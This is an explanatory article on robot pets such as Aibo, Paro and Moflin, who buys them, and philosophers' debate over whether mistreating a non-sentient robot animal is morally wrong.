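# Robots in the place of animals: does it matter morally how people treat them?

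## Robot animals and the question they raise

A robot animal is a robot that looks or behaves like an animal, or that people use as one. Most of those on sale in late 2026 are pets or therapy aids. They are small and usually furry or dog-shaped, and people stroke them, talk to them, carry them around and charge them at night. They have taken on animal roles, the roles in human life that dogs, cats and working animals used to fill. Many owners treat them much like pets. Philosophers disagree about whether owners have any moral reason to do so, since the machines, as far as almost anyone can tell, feel nothing.

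The word "robot" is used loosely. The usual working definition, given by Nyholm (2023) in *Social Robots and Society*, is a machine with a body, sensors that take in information about its surroundings, and actuators (motors and other moving parts) that let it respond in order to perform some task. A robot vacuum cleaner meets this definition. A social robot is a robot designed to interact with people in interpersonal ways, for instance by reacting to touch. Nearly all robot pets are social robots.

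### The machines

The best-known robot animal is Sony's dog, Aibo. Sony put the first one on sale in 1999 and sold more than 150,000 before ending the line in 2006, according to CP24's *Sony discontinues Japan sales of robot puppy ‘aibo’* (2026). Sony brought the dog back in 2018 as a 30-centimetre puppy with flapping ears and eyes that display emotions, and sold 20,000 in six months. In the United States it cost more than $3,000. Sony announced in June 2026 that Japanese sales would stop when stock ran out, and by late November Aibo had sold out and was no longer being made, as ABC News' *Sony's dog robot can't do chores but offers companionship* (2026) reported. Sony has promised to keep providing repairs, spare parts and the online service that stores each dog's memories.

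An Aibo has touch sensors on its head, chin, back and paws. Sony's manual page *Sensing features on aibo's body (Sensors, Cameras, Microphones)* also lists microphones that help it locate sounds, a wide-angle camera in the nose, a second camera at the waist for learning the layout of rooms, a light sensor, and distance sensors that make it back away from a drop. Its software stores its name, its owner's face and its surroundings. It barks, cocks its head, waddles up to people and acts happy when someone pets it. According to Sony's *Touching aibo*, a stroke on the head or back or under the chin counts as a compliment, and a tap on the back counts as a scolding. Sony asks owners not to tap too hard, citing the risk of a malfunction.

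Paro is a robot baby harp seal that the US Food and Drug Administration has certified as a medical device. Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology based it on animal-assisted therapy, in which patients spend time with live animals. It is 57 centimetres long and weighs about 2.5 kilograms. It cannot crawl, but it moves its flippers and neck, blinks, makes sounds and learns the name its users give it. Sheffield Robotics' *Paro seal* lists sensors for touch, light, sound, temperature and position, and displays of surprise, happiness and anger. According to Web Japan's *Cuddly Robot Comforts the Elderly*, Paro "gets angry when hit".

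Paro is also the robot animal with a substantial clinical literature. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in six Japanese group homes for people with dementia. Staff set the seal on a day-room table for an hour at a time, either once or three times a week, and mostly let the residents interact with it without help. After a month, with 85 residents in the analysis, the care workers' ratings of their own burden had improved by 3.3 points more in the three-times group, on a scale that runs to 60. Residents' symptoms also improved more in that group, but the difference (about 2 points) was not statistically significant. There was no comparison group without a seal, the pandemic cut the trial short, and the care workers who supplied the ratings could see how often Paro was used. The trial is therefore better evidence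 about how much to use Paro than about whether Paro works at all.

Moflin, from the Japanese electronics company Casio, is much simpler. It is a ball of fur weighing 260 grams, with a head that turns and tilts. It has a microphone, sensors for touch, light and motion, and software that moves a simulated mood around a map with regions such as "joy", "anxious", "lonely" and "calm". Patting, hugging and talking improve the mood, while neglect and sudden frights worsen it. Casio's list of questions and answers says that "Moflin does not possess actual emotions like humans do", but it also advises owners to "treat your AI friend just as you would a human or animal friend". The philosophical problem is more or less whether anyone has a moral reason to follow that advice if the first statement is true.

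Other makers have followed. The Straits Times' *Japan's entertainment robots diversify with AI, offer comfort* (2026) describes Sharp's Poketomo, a palm-sized talking meerkat, and Mirumi, which clips onto a bag and moves its head in response to sound or touch. Chinese robot pets include Ropet, Fuzozo, Huawei's Smart Hanhan and iMoochi, which the phone maker Nubia launched in July. China Daily's *AI pet mkt cat's meow for the lonely* (2026) reports that iMoochi has round screens for eyes and touch-sensitive fur, and imitates yawning and hunger. Some of these pets talk, including a Shanghai office worker's robot cat that greets her in the evening with "Welcome home, Mommy."

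The Familiar is the most ambitious of the announced machines. Colin Angle, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, showed a prototype in May 2026. The Next Web's *The man who put a Roomba in every home* describes a plush-covered, four-legged robot with touch-sensitive fur that follows people around the house and adapts to their habits. It does not speak. According to The Robot Report, Angle said it might instead greet an owner excitedly after work, back off when the owner is busy, or nudge someone who has been scrolling on a phone late at night to take a walk. It is not yet clear how much of this it will manage in an ordinary home. The company developing it expects to start selling it in 2027, at a cost similar to that of keeping a pet. Ira Renfrew, a co-founder of the company, insisted to Banino (2026), in *The AI experts behind this adorable robot*, that "a Familiar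 is not a pet replacement".

Four-legged patrol robots do some of a guard dog's work, but their makers see no need to make them cute. Jerry Wang, whose company sells rather forbidding models, told ABC News that "if you want some emotional attachment, you want a cute shape".

### Who buys them, and why

Wang Yimeng, 29, lives alone in Shanghai and works in the internet industry. Her landlord does not allow animals, and her overtime would have made it hard to look after one. This year she bought a robot pet called a Ropet, which she carries to work and on business trips. "It won't die, get sick or shed," she told China Daily, adding that for now this certainty appeals to her more than the responsibility of a real pet. Manufacturers are counting on many customers like her, since more than 125 million people in China live alone. Money is a smaller reason to choose a robot, though a dog in a Chinese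 city costs its owner about 3,000 yuan (under $450) a year.

Moflin's buyers look similar. Notebookcheck reports that it has sold especially well among women aged 35 to 45, and single and working women in Japan often describe it as a source of comfort. Casio recommends it to people with allergies. TechRadar's *Forget getting a puppy for Christmas* pitches robot pets to readers who want an animal without the feeding, walking and cleaning up.

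Institutions have their own reasons for using robot animals. Most Australian care homes for the elderly do not let residents keep pets, and even visiting animals raise worries about infection and the animals' welfare. *Evaluating a co-developed pet robot intervention and implementation for residents with dementia*, a study set in such homes, therefore treats pet robots as substitutes for live animals. Hospitals use them too. Moflins have kept children company on the wards of a Tokyo hospital since February. At St. Marianna University School of Medicine in Kawasaki, near Tokyo, an Aibo helps coax reluctant children into ear, nose and throat examinations. That hospital also brings in real dogs, which need food and care and can be temperamental, but Manabu Komori, a doctor there, was careful not to call the robot better.

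Buyers, then, want an animal's company without an animal's needs. Yet some become attached to their robots. In Japan, for example, some owners have held funerals for their Aibos, and others have given theirs up for "adoption" by hospitals.

### Five terms

The dispute about how to treat these machines depends on a handful of words that everyday speech uses loosely.

Something has *moral status* if it matters morally in its own right, so that people can wrong it. Someone who sets fire to a cat wrongs the cat, but burning a chair can at most wrong the chair's owner.

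*Sentience* is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. A dog with a broken leg is in pain, unlike a car with a broken axle.

Whether a robot is sentient is a separate question from whether anyone can wrong it, though many philosophers think that only sentient beings can be wronged. Some philosophers do not conclude that nobody can wrong a robot just because it isn't sentient.

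A *direct duty* is owed to the thing it concerns. For example, a dog's owner has a duty to the dog to feed it. An *indirect duty* concerns one thing but is owed to someone else or to oneself. If a man promises to water his neighbour's tomatoes, he has a duty to the neighbour, not to the tomatoes, to water them.

A *disposition* is a lasting tendency to feel and act in a certain way. A child who lets go of the cat's tail whenever the cat cries out has a disposition against causing pain.

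People readily attribute human or animal mental states to things without necessarily believing what they say. This habit, called anthropomorphism, complicates the use of all these terms. An owner who says Aibo is sulking may know that it is not. Nyholm describes social robots as machines that people perceive as in some sense alive while knowing that they are not.

### The unseen beating

Real cases of cruelty to robots tend to be messy. The robot may belong to somebody else, or a child may be watching, or the person may half believe that the thing can feel. A simpler, invented case helps to separate these considerations:

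A man who owns a robot dog beats it one evening while he is alone at home. He knows that it feels nothing, and nobody will ever find out what he did.

Most importantly, the robot in this case does not suffer. It may well react to the blows, since an Aibo registers a tap on the back as a scolding and Paro imitates anger. A robot dog could be built to cower or whimper. But this one feels nothing, and because the man knows this, he is not risking hurting something either. The case therefore leaves aside the separate problem of how to treat a machine that might be sentient.

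The man also owns the robot he beats, so he damages no one else's property. If he had attacked the Aibo in Kawasaki, he would have wronged the hospital and perhaps the children who look forward to seeing it. He may have wasted $3,000, but smashing an equally expensive television would have wasted just as much, so the waste cannot be what is special about beating a robot dog.

Nobody sees him do it, so no child learns from him to treat dogs this way, and nobody who was fond of the robot has to hear about it afterwards.

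That leaves mostly the man to consider. He strikes something shaped like a dog, it responds somewhat as a dog would, and he carries on. The case leaves his motive open. He might be in a rage, bored, or amused by the robot's reactions. He may have named the robot and come home to it for years. Only the beating itself is secret, so the description doesn't rule out that he will be rougher next month with his sister's real dog, or that the evening will leave him unchanged.

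Has he done anything wrong? One answer is no, because the beating could be wrong only if the robot had moral status, and it has none. This answer comes from the properties view, on which an entity's moral status depends on its own properties, usually on whether it is sentient. Nyholm reports that the philosopher Vincent Müller thinks one can no more wrong a social robot than a pencil or a toaster, although one may wrong its owner.

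The rival answer is that cruelty to a robot companion matters because it forms bad dispositions in the person or reveals ones he already has, whatever the robot is. This idea comes from Immanuel Kant's argument about dogs. Robert Sparrow has recently made a related claim, that kicking a robot dog can reflect poorly on a person's character.

A third view rejects the choice between the robot's nature and the man's character. It holds that an entity's moral standing arises from how people relate to it and cannot be determined from its properties alone. Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, the view's best-known defenders, call it relational.

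## Whether taking over an animal's role matters by itself

A shorter argument may show that the man with the robot dog has done something wrong. People have duties to their dogs, and his robot has taken the place of a dog, so perhaps he has taken on some of a dog owner's duties. This argument depends on what it means to take a dog's place, rather than on what the robot feels or what the beating does to the man's character.

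### Function, position and expectations

Part of an animal's role is its function. An ox pulls a plough, a guard dog barks at strangers, and a therapy dog calms patients. Another part is its social position. A beagle kept as a family pet has a different position from a beagle in a laboratory, though they may come from the same litter. Expectations go with the position. People expect a pet dog to come when called and not to bite the children, and they expect its owner to feed it, take it to the vet and not leave it tied up in the rain.

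A machine can take over some of this without the rest. A burglar alarm does part of a guard dog's job, but no family thinks of the alarm as a member of the household. A robot pet takes over more. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), a report that includes forecasts for robot pets, defines pets as social companions in an asymmetric role: people provide for their needs and get emotional engagement in return. Wang Yimeng's Ropet fits this fairly well, if charging it counts as providing for a need. (The same definition adds that pets are "suitable objects for our affection", which assumes part of what is in dispute.)

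It is hard to separate a companion's function from its position. A tractor can pull a plough without anyone treating it as a horse, but Paro presumably calms a patient only if the patient strokes it and responds to it somewhat as they would to an animal. *Beyond Tasks* (2026), a robotics paper that proposes building robots around animal-like behaviour, recommends pet robots for research partly because nobody needs a pet to be productive, which leaves room to study play, attachment and the expectations people form about a robot over time. So if any machine takes on an animal's moral claims along with its job, it will probably be a companion.

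People have been slower to expect of robot pet owners what they expect of animal owners. Neighbours will not criticise an owner who leaves a Moflin in a drawer for a year.

### Darling's comparison of robots with animals

Kate Darling, who studies human-robot interaction at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has made the best-known case for thinking about robots as people think about animals. In *The New Breed*, Darling (2022) argues mainly against comparing robots to humans, which she thinks leads people to assume that machines will replace workers and friends one for one. Animals offer another model because, like robots, they sense their surroundings, make their own decisions and learn, and their abilities differ from human ones. People have used animals for work, weaponry and companionship, and in her view the animals supplemented human skills and relationships without replacing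 them.

Some of her parallels are very close. In Freethink's interview *Meet MIT's Kate Darling*, she points out that pigeons once carried medicine and took aerial photographs, as drones do now, and that navies have used dolphins to find mines, a job underwater robots are starting to do.

None of this commits Darling to the argument about the man and his robot dog. She denies that robots and animals are the same, and writes that robots suffer "no differently than a kitchen blender". Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, who write on the ethics of technology, object to comparisons with animals because animals suffer and robots do not, but Darling already accepts that premise. She does not say that a robot acquires a dog's moral claims by doing a dog's work. Even her proposal to give social robots some legal protection, described in Selinger's *How we treat animals will inform our future with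 robots*, is based on a worry that people will get used to mistreating lifelike machines.

In *Do we love robots more than animals?*, Darling claims that people will sort robots much as they have sorted animals. Western societies have divided animals into tools, products and companions with little regard for what the animals are like, and she sees the same thing beginning with machines. She reports that more than 80 percent of Roomba vacuum cleaners have names, and that some owners turn down a new replacement because they want their own Roomba repaired and returned. Her main lesson is that people should treat animals much better than they do, and she does not conclude that people owe the Roomba anything.

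The Roomba is also a problem for anyone who argues that we have a duty to treat robots well because they take over animals' roles. People grow fond of it even though it replaced a broom or an ordinary vacuum cleaner, not an animal.

### Tractors, oxen and toy dogs

Taking over an animal's work is not enough to give a machine the animal's moral claims. Tractors replaced horses in the same fields, often for the same farmers. If doing the horse's job were enough, farmers would have had some reason to rest their tractors on hot days and to feel uneasy about selling them for scrap. Nobody thought they did, and this does not seem to have been a mistake.

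*Animals and the Frontiers of Citizenship* (Kymlicka and Donaldson 2014) discusses a case that supports the same point, in which two animals stopped doing their job. Bill and Lou were oxen who ploughed the fields of Green Mountain College in Vermont for ten years. Then Lou injured his leg, and Bill would not work with a new partner. The college decided to kill them both and serve them as hamburgers in its cafeteria. A nearby sanctuary offered to take the oxen for free, but the college refused, arguing that they would keep consuming resources and emitting greenhouse gases without earning their keep as "petroleum-free tractors". Many people were outraged.

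If only function mattered, the college's reasoning would be hard to fault, since it is perfectly sensible to scrap a tractor that costs more than it produces. The wrong done to Bill and Lou has to come from something that a tractor lacks. They could suffer, for a start, and they had lives to lose. They had also spent ten years working with students who knew them by name. (Even Kant, who denied that people have duties to animals, thought that an old dog's long service called for something like gratitude.)

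A robot's social position is a better reason to treat it well than its function, but a toy dog shows the limits of this reason. Suppose a girl has a plush dog with a name, which sleeps on her bed and comes on family holidays, and her brother has a robot dog with the same privileges. If position alone gave a thing some claim to good treatment, the plush dog would have as strong a claim as the robot. Yet a parent who beats the plush dog with a stick to get the dust out has done nothing odd. Doing the same to a robot dog that yelps at every blow is at least unpleasant to imagine. Since both have the same position in the household, any moral difference between the two cases must come from how the robot behaves.

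Survey evidence supports the same conclusion, at least about what people think. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) reports a survey in which 1,163 Americans read descriptions of pairs of artificial beings and chose which it would be more wrong to harm. The researchers varied the beings' features at random so they could estimate the effect of each one separately. Of the purposes a being could have, social companionship made people most likely to choose it. Compared with that purpose, being a subject of scientific experiments lowered the chance by 8 percentage points, being a business worker by 10 and being an entertainer by 12. Expressing emotions "to a great extent", rather than not at all, raised the chance by 22 points. People therefore gave some weight to the role, but about twice as much to emotional expression. The beings existed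 only as short written descriptions, and none had an animal's body, so the exact ratio probably means little for Aibo.

The role may also matter partly because of what people infer from it. In *Mind Perception of Robots Varies With Their Economic Versus Social Function*, Wang and Krumhuber (2018) gave 151 people in London descriptions of four robots. Everyone read about the same basic abilities, but some people read that the robots would do social jobs, such as keeping lonely people company, while others read that they would do commercial jobs, such as helping customers in a shop. On a scale of 0 to 100, people rated the robots' capacity to have emotions at 26 on average when the jobs were social and about 14 when they were commercial. Ratings of the robots' ability to think hardly differed.

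In another of their studies, 110 people rated how willing they were to let each of four robots take an electromagnetic shock to spare the other three. They were least willing to sacrifice the robot of high social value, which scored 2.95 on a scale up to 7. The robot of high economic value scored 3.60, and the robots of low social value and low economic value each scored about 5.5. Being useful thus made more difference than being a companion. The more feeling people attributed to a robot, the less willing they were to sacrifice it, though the correlation was modest (−0.33) and does not show which judgement came first.

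Still, the pattern fits the idea that calling a robot a companion leads people to suspect that it feels something. If so, the role does not matter by itself even in people's judgements.

### One species, several roles

The best evidence that roles make a difference comes from how people treat animals. In NPR's *Pets, Pests And Food* (2019), the psychologist Hal Herzog recalls that when his young son's pet mouse, Willie, died, the family held a funeral. A couple of days later, his wife found mouse droppings in the kitchen. Herzog bought and set a trap, and by the next morning the second mouse was dead, though nothing suggests that it had been less able to suffer than Willie.

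The law makes similar distinctions. During Hurricane Katrina, officials told people leaving New Orleans to abandon their pets, and many refused to go. American federal law now requires emergency services to have the training and equipment to rescue companion animals. Kymlicka and Donaldson point out that this requirement does not cover farm or laboratory animals. It therefore excludes a laboratory rabbit, though it presumably covers a rabbit kept as a pet.

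So an animal's role changes how people treat it, but it doesn't follow that it should. One reason for doubt is that the role also changes what people believe about the animal. In *The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing*, Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011) had people read about an animal in a distant country. Those who learned that it counted as food there thought it less capable of suffering. Learning that someone had killed it did not have this effect.

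People attribute less suffering to an animal when it is called food, and more feeling to a robot when it is called a companion. The robot's label might carry a little information, since engineers may build companions to be more expressive, but the animal's label carries none, because local eating habits do not alter an animal's nerves. The common intuition that roles matter is therefore rather weak evidence that they do. Anyone who thinks the role alone should determine treatment must also accept whatever treatment comes with being a laboratory rabbit. Darling rejects that view, and told Freethink that Western societies have protected only animals that are cute, culturally valued or emotionally close to people, which she calls hypocritical.

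Most people think that a woman owes more to her own dog than to a wolf in the mountains, and that this is not just prejudice. Philosophers have explained this extra duty in two very different ways, and the difference matters a great deal if the dog is a robot.

### Duties on top of sentience

Clare Palmer, a philosopher at Texas A&M University, starts from the claim that animals matter because they can feel pain and their lives can go better or worse for them. In *Animal Ethics in Context* (2011), she thinks that many theories of animal ethics go wrong by considering only these capacities. If capacities alone determined what people owe animals, people would owe the same to a house cat and a Scottish wildcat, and anyone who thought pet dogs should get veterinary care would have to think wolves should get it too.

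Palmer argues that what people owe an animal also depends on their relationship to it. Parents owe their child special care because they created someone who depends on them, and a person who injures somebody owes that victim something that bystanders do not. She argues that people likewise have special responsibilities to care for animals they have made dependent and vulnerable through breeding, such as dogs, which they don't have towards independent wild animals.

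Affection does not create these duties. Palmer asks instead who made the animal dependent, whatever anyone feels about it. According to *Palmer, Ch 3*, lecture notes on her book, she worries that people can avoid growing fond of farm and laboratory animals just by keeping them out of sight. Racists' warm feelings are also no guide to whom they should help.

Kymlicka and Donaldson also start with an animal's capacities and then add duties based on its relationship with humans. They hold that sentience is enough to give an animal basic rights, including rights to life and liberty, and that dogs and wolves have these rights equally. But humans have brought dogs into their society and its schemes of cooperation, so dogs should also have the rights of members. These include health care, safe working conditions and a retirement, which Bill and Lou should have had. Members also have responsibilities,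 such as learning not to bite. *Reply to Clare Palmer*, which takes a consequentialist approach (judging practices by their results), also treats duties from special relationships as additional to those based on an animal's capacities.

Much of the relationship Palmer describes remains when the dog is a robot. Sony created Aibo, and each Aibo relies on people for electricity and upkeep, with no prospect of living independently. It is arguably more dependent than a dog, which could scavenge.

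The duty to care for an animal still does not extend to a robot that takes its place. For Palmer, parents owe care to someone who needs them in order to thrive, and thriving, in her sense, requires a life that can go better or worse for the one living it. A robot with a flat battery stops moving but does not go hungry, and Moflin is no worse off when its owner's neglect lowers its simulated mood. Kymlicka and Donaldson's rights have the same problem, because a retired Aibo would not benefit from its retirement. On both accounts, a relationship can add duties only toward a creature that has a welfare.

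A defender of the robot might say that owners take on duties by choosing to keep a pet. But a duty taken on by choice is normally owed to someone, as the promise about the tomatoes was, and the man with the robot dog hasn't promised anyone anything.

Dead animals are a harder case. Milburn's *A novel argument for vegetarianism?* extends Kymlicka and Donaldson's political approach to argue for respect for animal corpses, which feel nothing. Perhaps, then, duties that grow out of a relationship can outlast sentience. But the corpse was once an animal with its own life and a place among the people who knew it, and respect for its remains seems to depend on that past. A robot dog has no such past, so a defender of robots would need a further argument to show that they are owed respect too.

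### Diamond on what makes something a pet

Palmer and the theories she criticises share a starting point that Cora Diamond rejects. Diamond's *Eating Meat and Eating People* (1978) replied to Peter Singer and Tom Regan, who argued that animals have claims on people because they can suffer and have interests. Diamond was a vegetarian, but she thought their argument missed most of what matters in how people treat animals and one another.

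Diamond's main example is that people do not eat their dead, even those who die in car accidents and whose flesh might be perfectly good, or their own amputated limbs. Concern for suffering cannot explain this, since the thought of being eaten after death distresses people only because of what they already take eating a dead person to be. Diamond concludes that some very basic ways of treating people are part of what it is to think of someone as a human being, and do not rest on what people are capable of. Gleeson (2008), in *Eating Meat and Reading Diamond*, uses Diamond's paper to argue against the common philosophical view that being human plays no important role in moral thinking.

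Diamond says something similar about pets. People give a pet a name, let it into the house and speak to it in ways they would not speak to a cow or a squirrel. They do not eat it, and people who did eat their pets "would not have pets in the same sense". She denies that any capacity of the animal entitles it to this treatment.

If the way people treat pets never depended on the animals' capacities, the same treatment should still be appropriate for a pet without sentience. The robot dog has a name and lives in the house, and its owner talks to it. By these criteria, it could be as much a pet as a spaniel.

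This argument has little force against the man who beats his robot dog. Diamond says that "morally wrong" is not the right description even of eating a pet. Someone who does that doesn't have a pet in the ordinary sense. By the same reasoning, the man who beats his robot dog may show only that it is no longer a pet to him, or never was one. He could agree and call it a gadget. Diamond's account explains that he has stopped treating the robot as a pet, but it doesn't seem to give him a reason to keep treating it as one.

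Diamond saw a related danger that an account like hers might justify slavery, since people in a slave society also learn from its practices what a slave is and how to treat one. She answers that the role of slave depends on already recognising slaves as people. Slaveholders know that their slaves are people, but withhold some of what normally goes with that knowledge. She imagines a hard-headed slaveholder whose neighbour frees his slaves on his deathbed. The slaveholder might think the neighbour foolish, but not mad, as he would if the neighbour had freed his cows. The label "vermin" similarly excludes certain animals from the response that people give to animals in general.

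This answer lets Diamond criticise a role, but it seems to help the robot very little. A family that began to treat Willie as vermin would be taking something away from an animal, whereas a robot dog whose owner begins to treat it as an appliance just goes back to being treated like almost every other machine.

Diamond holds that the particular roles rest on the idea of a *fellow creature*. She means a being that is mortal, as humans are, and whose company people may seek, not a biological category. A robot dog can certainly be company, but it is more doubtful that it is mortal. Still, some owners hold funerals for their robots, and Diamond allows that the notion of a fellow creature is very flexible.

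Diamond was writing about animals, and readers could probably take her account either to include robots or to exclude them, though it leaves more room for them than Palmer's does. But she also admits that her approach is no use with someone who has no fellow-creature response, and the man with the robot dog may be such a person.

### What the role argument needs

Taking over a dog's role therefore does not by itself give a robot or anyone else a claim against the man. The argument needs another premise, which the examples may help identify.

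Behaviour could be what matters. In the example of the two children, the only difference between the robot dog and the plush dog is that the robot yelps. Anyone who relies on this difference has to explain why a yelp matters when the robot feels no pain.

Another possibility is that attachment makes people's treatment of a robot matter morally. This would distinguish a man who has come home to his robot for years from one who unpacked his yesterday. But it would also apply to some Roombas and not to a robot dog that nobody loves, so taking over an animal's role would matter little. Anyone who holds this view would also have to answer Palmer's doubts about affection.

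Or the premise could concern the man's character, and what it takes to keep hitting something that looks and sounds like a dog. Many people think about character in such cases. When Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, showed 201 people videos of robot abuse, comments shifted from damaged property towards the abuser's character as the robots became more human-like. On this version of the premise, the robot's role still matters somewhat, because the man may well bring to a robot that fills a dog's place in his home the habits and feelings he would bring to a dog.

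## The view that only the robot's own moral status matters

People who hold the properties view would say that a robot doesn't gain moral status because it yelps, or because its owner is fond of it or has a nasty temper. Its owner can wrong it only if it has moral status, and it has moral status only if it can feel. Torrance (2014) defends a version of this view that he calls realist. Realists hold that whether a being can consciously suffer is an objective fact, and that its moral status depends closely on that fact, regardless of what other people agree to think about it.

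This view is probably the most common starting point in writing on robot ethics. Harris and Anthis (2021), in *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, reviewed 294 works on whether robots and other artificial beings deserve moral consideration. The writers seemed to rely most often on sentience or consciousness as the criterion. Others proposed autonomy, self-control, rationality, dignity or virtue, but a robot dog would hardly come closer to meeting those criteria.

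### Johnson and Verdicchio's argument

Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *Why robots should not be treated like animals*, accept that robots and animals have a good deal in common. Both can help people with their work, for example, and people grow attached to both. But they think the comparison misleads anyone who uses it to decide what people owe to robots. John Danaher, who disagrees with them, summarises their reasoning in *Are robots like animals?* (2019) more or less as follows:

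1. Animals can suffer.
2. Robots cannot suffer and never will, except in a metaphorical sense.
3. Animals have moral status because they can suffer.
4. The comparison with animals is therefore misleading as a guide to the moral status of robots.

Premise 1 is safe enough here, since robot pets mostly imitate dogs, cats and other mammals. Premise 2 covers both present and future robots. Almost everyone would agree that an Aibo cannot suffer. The claim that no robot ever will is much bolder, and Danaher has some reason to complain that Johnson and Verdicchio assert it with little argument. They say that future robots may have states that people equate with suffering, but that it is unclear what this could mean except as a metaphor. The man with the robot dog needs only the claim about present robots.

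Even if Johnson and Verdicchio are right that the comparison with animals fails, robots might have moral status for some other reason. Danaher mentions the capacity to reason, which is roughly what Kant thought gave humans their special standing. Johnson and Verdicchio accept this, but reply that people who compare robots with animals are not usually making that argument. To show that nobody can wrong a robot dog, they would also need the premise that nothing has moral status unless it can feel.

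### DeGrazia on having a sake

David DeGrazia, a philosopher at George Washington University, argues for that premise in *Robots with Moral Status?* (2022). He starts with the example of someone who torments a cat for fun. This is wrong because of what it does to the cat, and people ought to refrain for the cat's sake. DeGrazia concludes that only something with a "sake", which he takes to mean interests, can have moral status. He defines a thing as having moral status if and only if it has interests, moral agents have obligations about how to treat it, and those obligations are based on its interests.

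DeGrazia concludes that all sentient beings have interests and that nothing else does. A car needs oil to run properly, and a painting needs protection from vandals to stay beautiful, but it doesn't matter to either of them whether they get it, because they don't experience what happens to them. He thinks the same is true of plants, which need water but cannot care whether they get it.

Sentience, as DeGrazia uses the term, covers more than bodily pain. He imagines a robot with no physical sensations whose job is to get a child to school on time, and which is frustrated when the child arrives late. If the robot really minded, it would be sentient. Another robot might think consciously and pursue goals without minding whether it reached them, and DeGrazia says that nothing could be done for that robot's sake.

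The philosopher Frances Kamm objected to this last claim with the example of angel-like beings that feel neither pleasure nor displeasure but have values and prefer to act on them. Someone who got in their way would seem to be acting against their interests. DeGrazia replies that the angels are either frustrated when they fail, which would make them sentient, or so indifferent that nothing can harm them. He holds this view tentatively, and tells readers who disagree that they can amend his criterion to include conscious beings with values. A robot dog would still have to be conscious to meet the amended criterion.

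DeGrazia admits that he has given reasons for his view, not a proof. The step most open to doubt is probably his inference that something that feels nothing has no interests, since many people would say that drought is bad for a tree. His fallback is that a plant's interests, if it has any, are too weak to give it much of a claim on anyone. On that basis, a robot dog might have about as strong a claim as a plant. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel deny that an entity's properties determine its moral standing, a challenge that DeGrazia mentions only in a footnote.

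His version of the properties view is more open to robots having moral status than Johnson and Verdicchio's. He expects that some people will refuse to give moral status to any artificial being, whatever it can feel, and compares this with prejudice against other species. He thinks that if robots were sentient, lived in people's homes and depended on them as pets do, people ought to look after their basic needs. The view excludes current robot dogs because they lack the relevant properties, but it would have to include any future ones that acquired them.

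### Corpses, paintings and keepsakes

People have moral reasons to take care with many things that feel nothing. So even if nobody can wrong a robot, people may still have moral reasons to treat it one way rather than another.

A medical student who poses a cadaver for a joke photograph does something wrong, though the cadaver has no mental life and so, on DeGrazia's account, no interests. Someone who slashes a Rembrandt in a museum also does something wrong. So does a man who, while looking after his neighbour's flat, throws out a chipped mug that belonged to her late mother, even though nobody would have paid anything for it.

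A defender of the properties view can reasonably reply that these reasons all concern people. The neighbour has wronged the woman, not the mug. If she had thrown it out herself, there would be nothing to object to. The vandal has damaged the museum's property and deprived other people of the chance to see the painting.

The student is a harder case, because his joke seems wrong even if nobody ever finds out. But the body belonged to someone who may have had firm wishes about it and presumably would not have donated it for this. The joke may therefore wrong that person, though people disagree about whether anyone can wrong the dead.

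Paintings may be an exception. Some people feel that the last human alive would do something wrong by burning a Rembrandt, even though nobody would be left to miss it. If they are right, beauty gives people a reason to preserve things, whether or not doing so serves anyone's interests. This would do little to protect a mass-produced robot dog. Similarly, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson says in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) that if a robot happened to be a unique piece of fine art, its owner would owe it what people owe to other art.

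So a thing's own moral status is not the only thing that can give people reasons about how to treat it. A more careful defender would say that these reasons always come from some being with moral status, except perhaps when they concern beauty. Bryson writes that people have obligations "regarding robots, but not really to them", meaning indirect duties rather than direct ones.

This makes the view more plausible, but it also means that its defenders cannot rule out a duty to treat robots well just by showing that robots feel nothing. Johnson and Verdicchio accept that society would have some reason to act if cruelty to robots made people crueller to one another. They doubt that it does, noting that farmers and slaughterhouse workers are not known for violence to people, and suggest that if it did, changing the robots might be the better response.

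### Danaher's behavioural test

In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, Danaher disputes the argument's second premise. He agrees that sentience may be the ultimate basis of moral status, but asks how anyone could know that a robot lacks it. He calls his answer ethical behaviourism.

Nobody can observe another creature's pain. People infer that a dog is in pain when it yelps, recoils and afterwards avoids whatever hurt it. According to Danaher, people have only this sort of evidence, even about each other. He therefore proposes that people should give a robot the same moral status as a dog if it is "roughly performatively equivalent" to one, meaning that it consistently behaves like a dog in the respects that lead people to think dogs matter. Anyone who refuses has to reconsider whether yelping and recoiling are good evidence of pain in dogs. The owner of such a robot might need a strong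 moral justification for damaging it, erasing its memories or even switching it off.

Danaher defends this with an example. A man learns that his wife of twenty years is a silicon-based alien. She is as loving as ever. It would be monstrous for him to decide that she no longer matters, so what a being is made of cannot settle its moral status. Danaher also thinks that origins matter less than people suppose. Breeders have designed dogs to some extent, and genetic engineers may one day design babies, but nobody thinks those babies would have a lower moral status than other children.

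Danaher does not think that one convincing yelp is enough. If a friend limps into your office complaining of a sore leg, and you see him jumping up and down in the street the next day, his later behaviour gives you good reason to think he was faking. Danaher says robots can deceive people in the same way and people should test them properly, but he denies that anyone can dismiss a consistent performance as fake merely because they suspect there is no feeling behind it.

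### The robot that yelps by design

Jilles Smids, a philosopher of technology, argues in *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* (2020) that Danaher misdescribes how people reason about animals. On his account, people infer that a dog is in pain because pain best explains what it does, rather than simply matching its behaviour against a list. A hamster and a lion behave very differently when hurt, and neither behaves much like a human, yet people readily conclude that both feel pain.

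If somebody kicks a robot dog that behaves just like a real one, it will scream and shrink away. Smids compares two explanations, that the robot is in pain and that engineers designed it to react this way. The second is far better because it fits what is known about how the robot came to exist. Its makers wanted a lifelike scream and had no idea how to produce pain, which would have complicated the design without improving the product.

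A robot dog's physical makeup gives a further reason to doubt that it can feel. A real dog's nerves and brain resemble a human's because dogs and humans share ancestors, and this resemblance is important evidence that dogs feel. Robot dogs have no such nerves or brain, so that evidence is missing for them. This does not prove that silicon cannot support feeling, and Smids does not say that it does.

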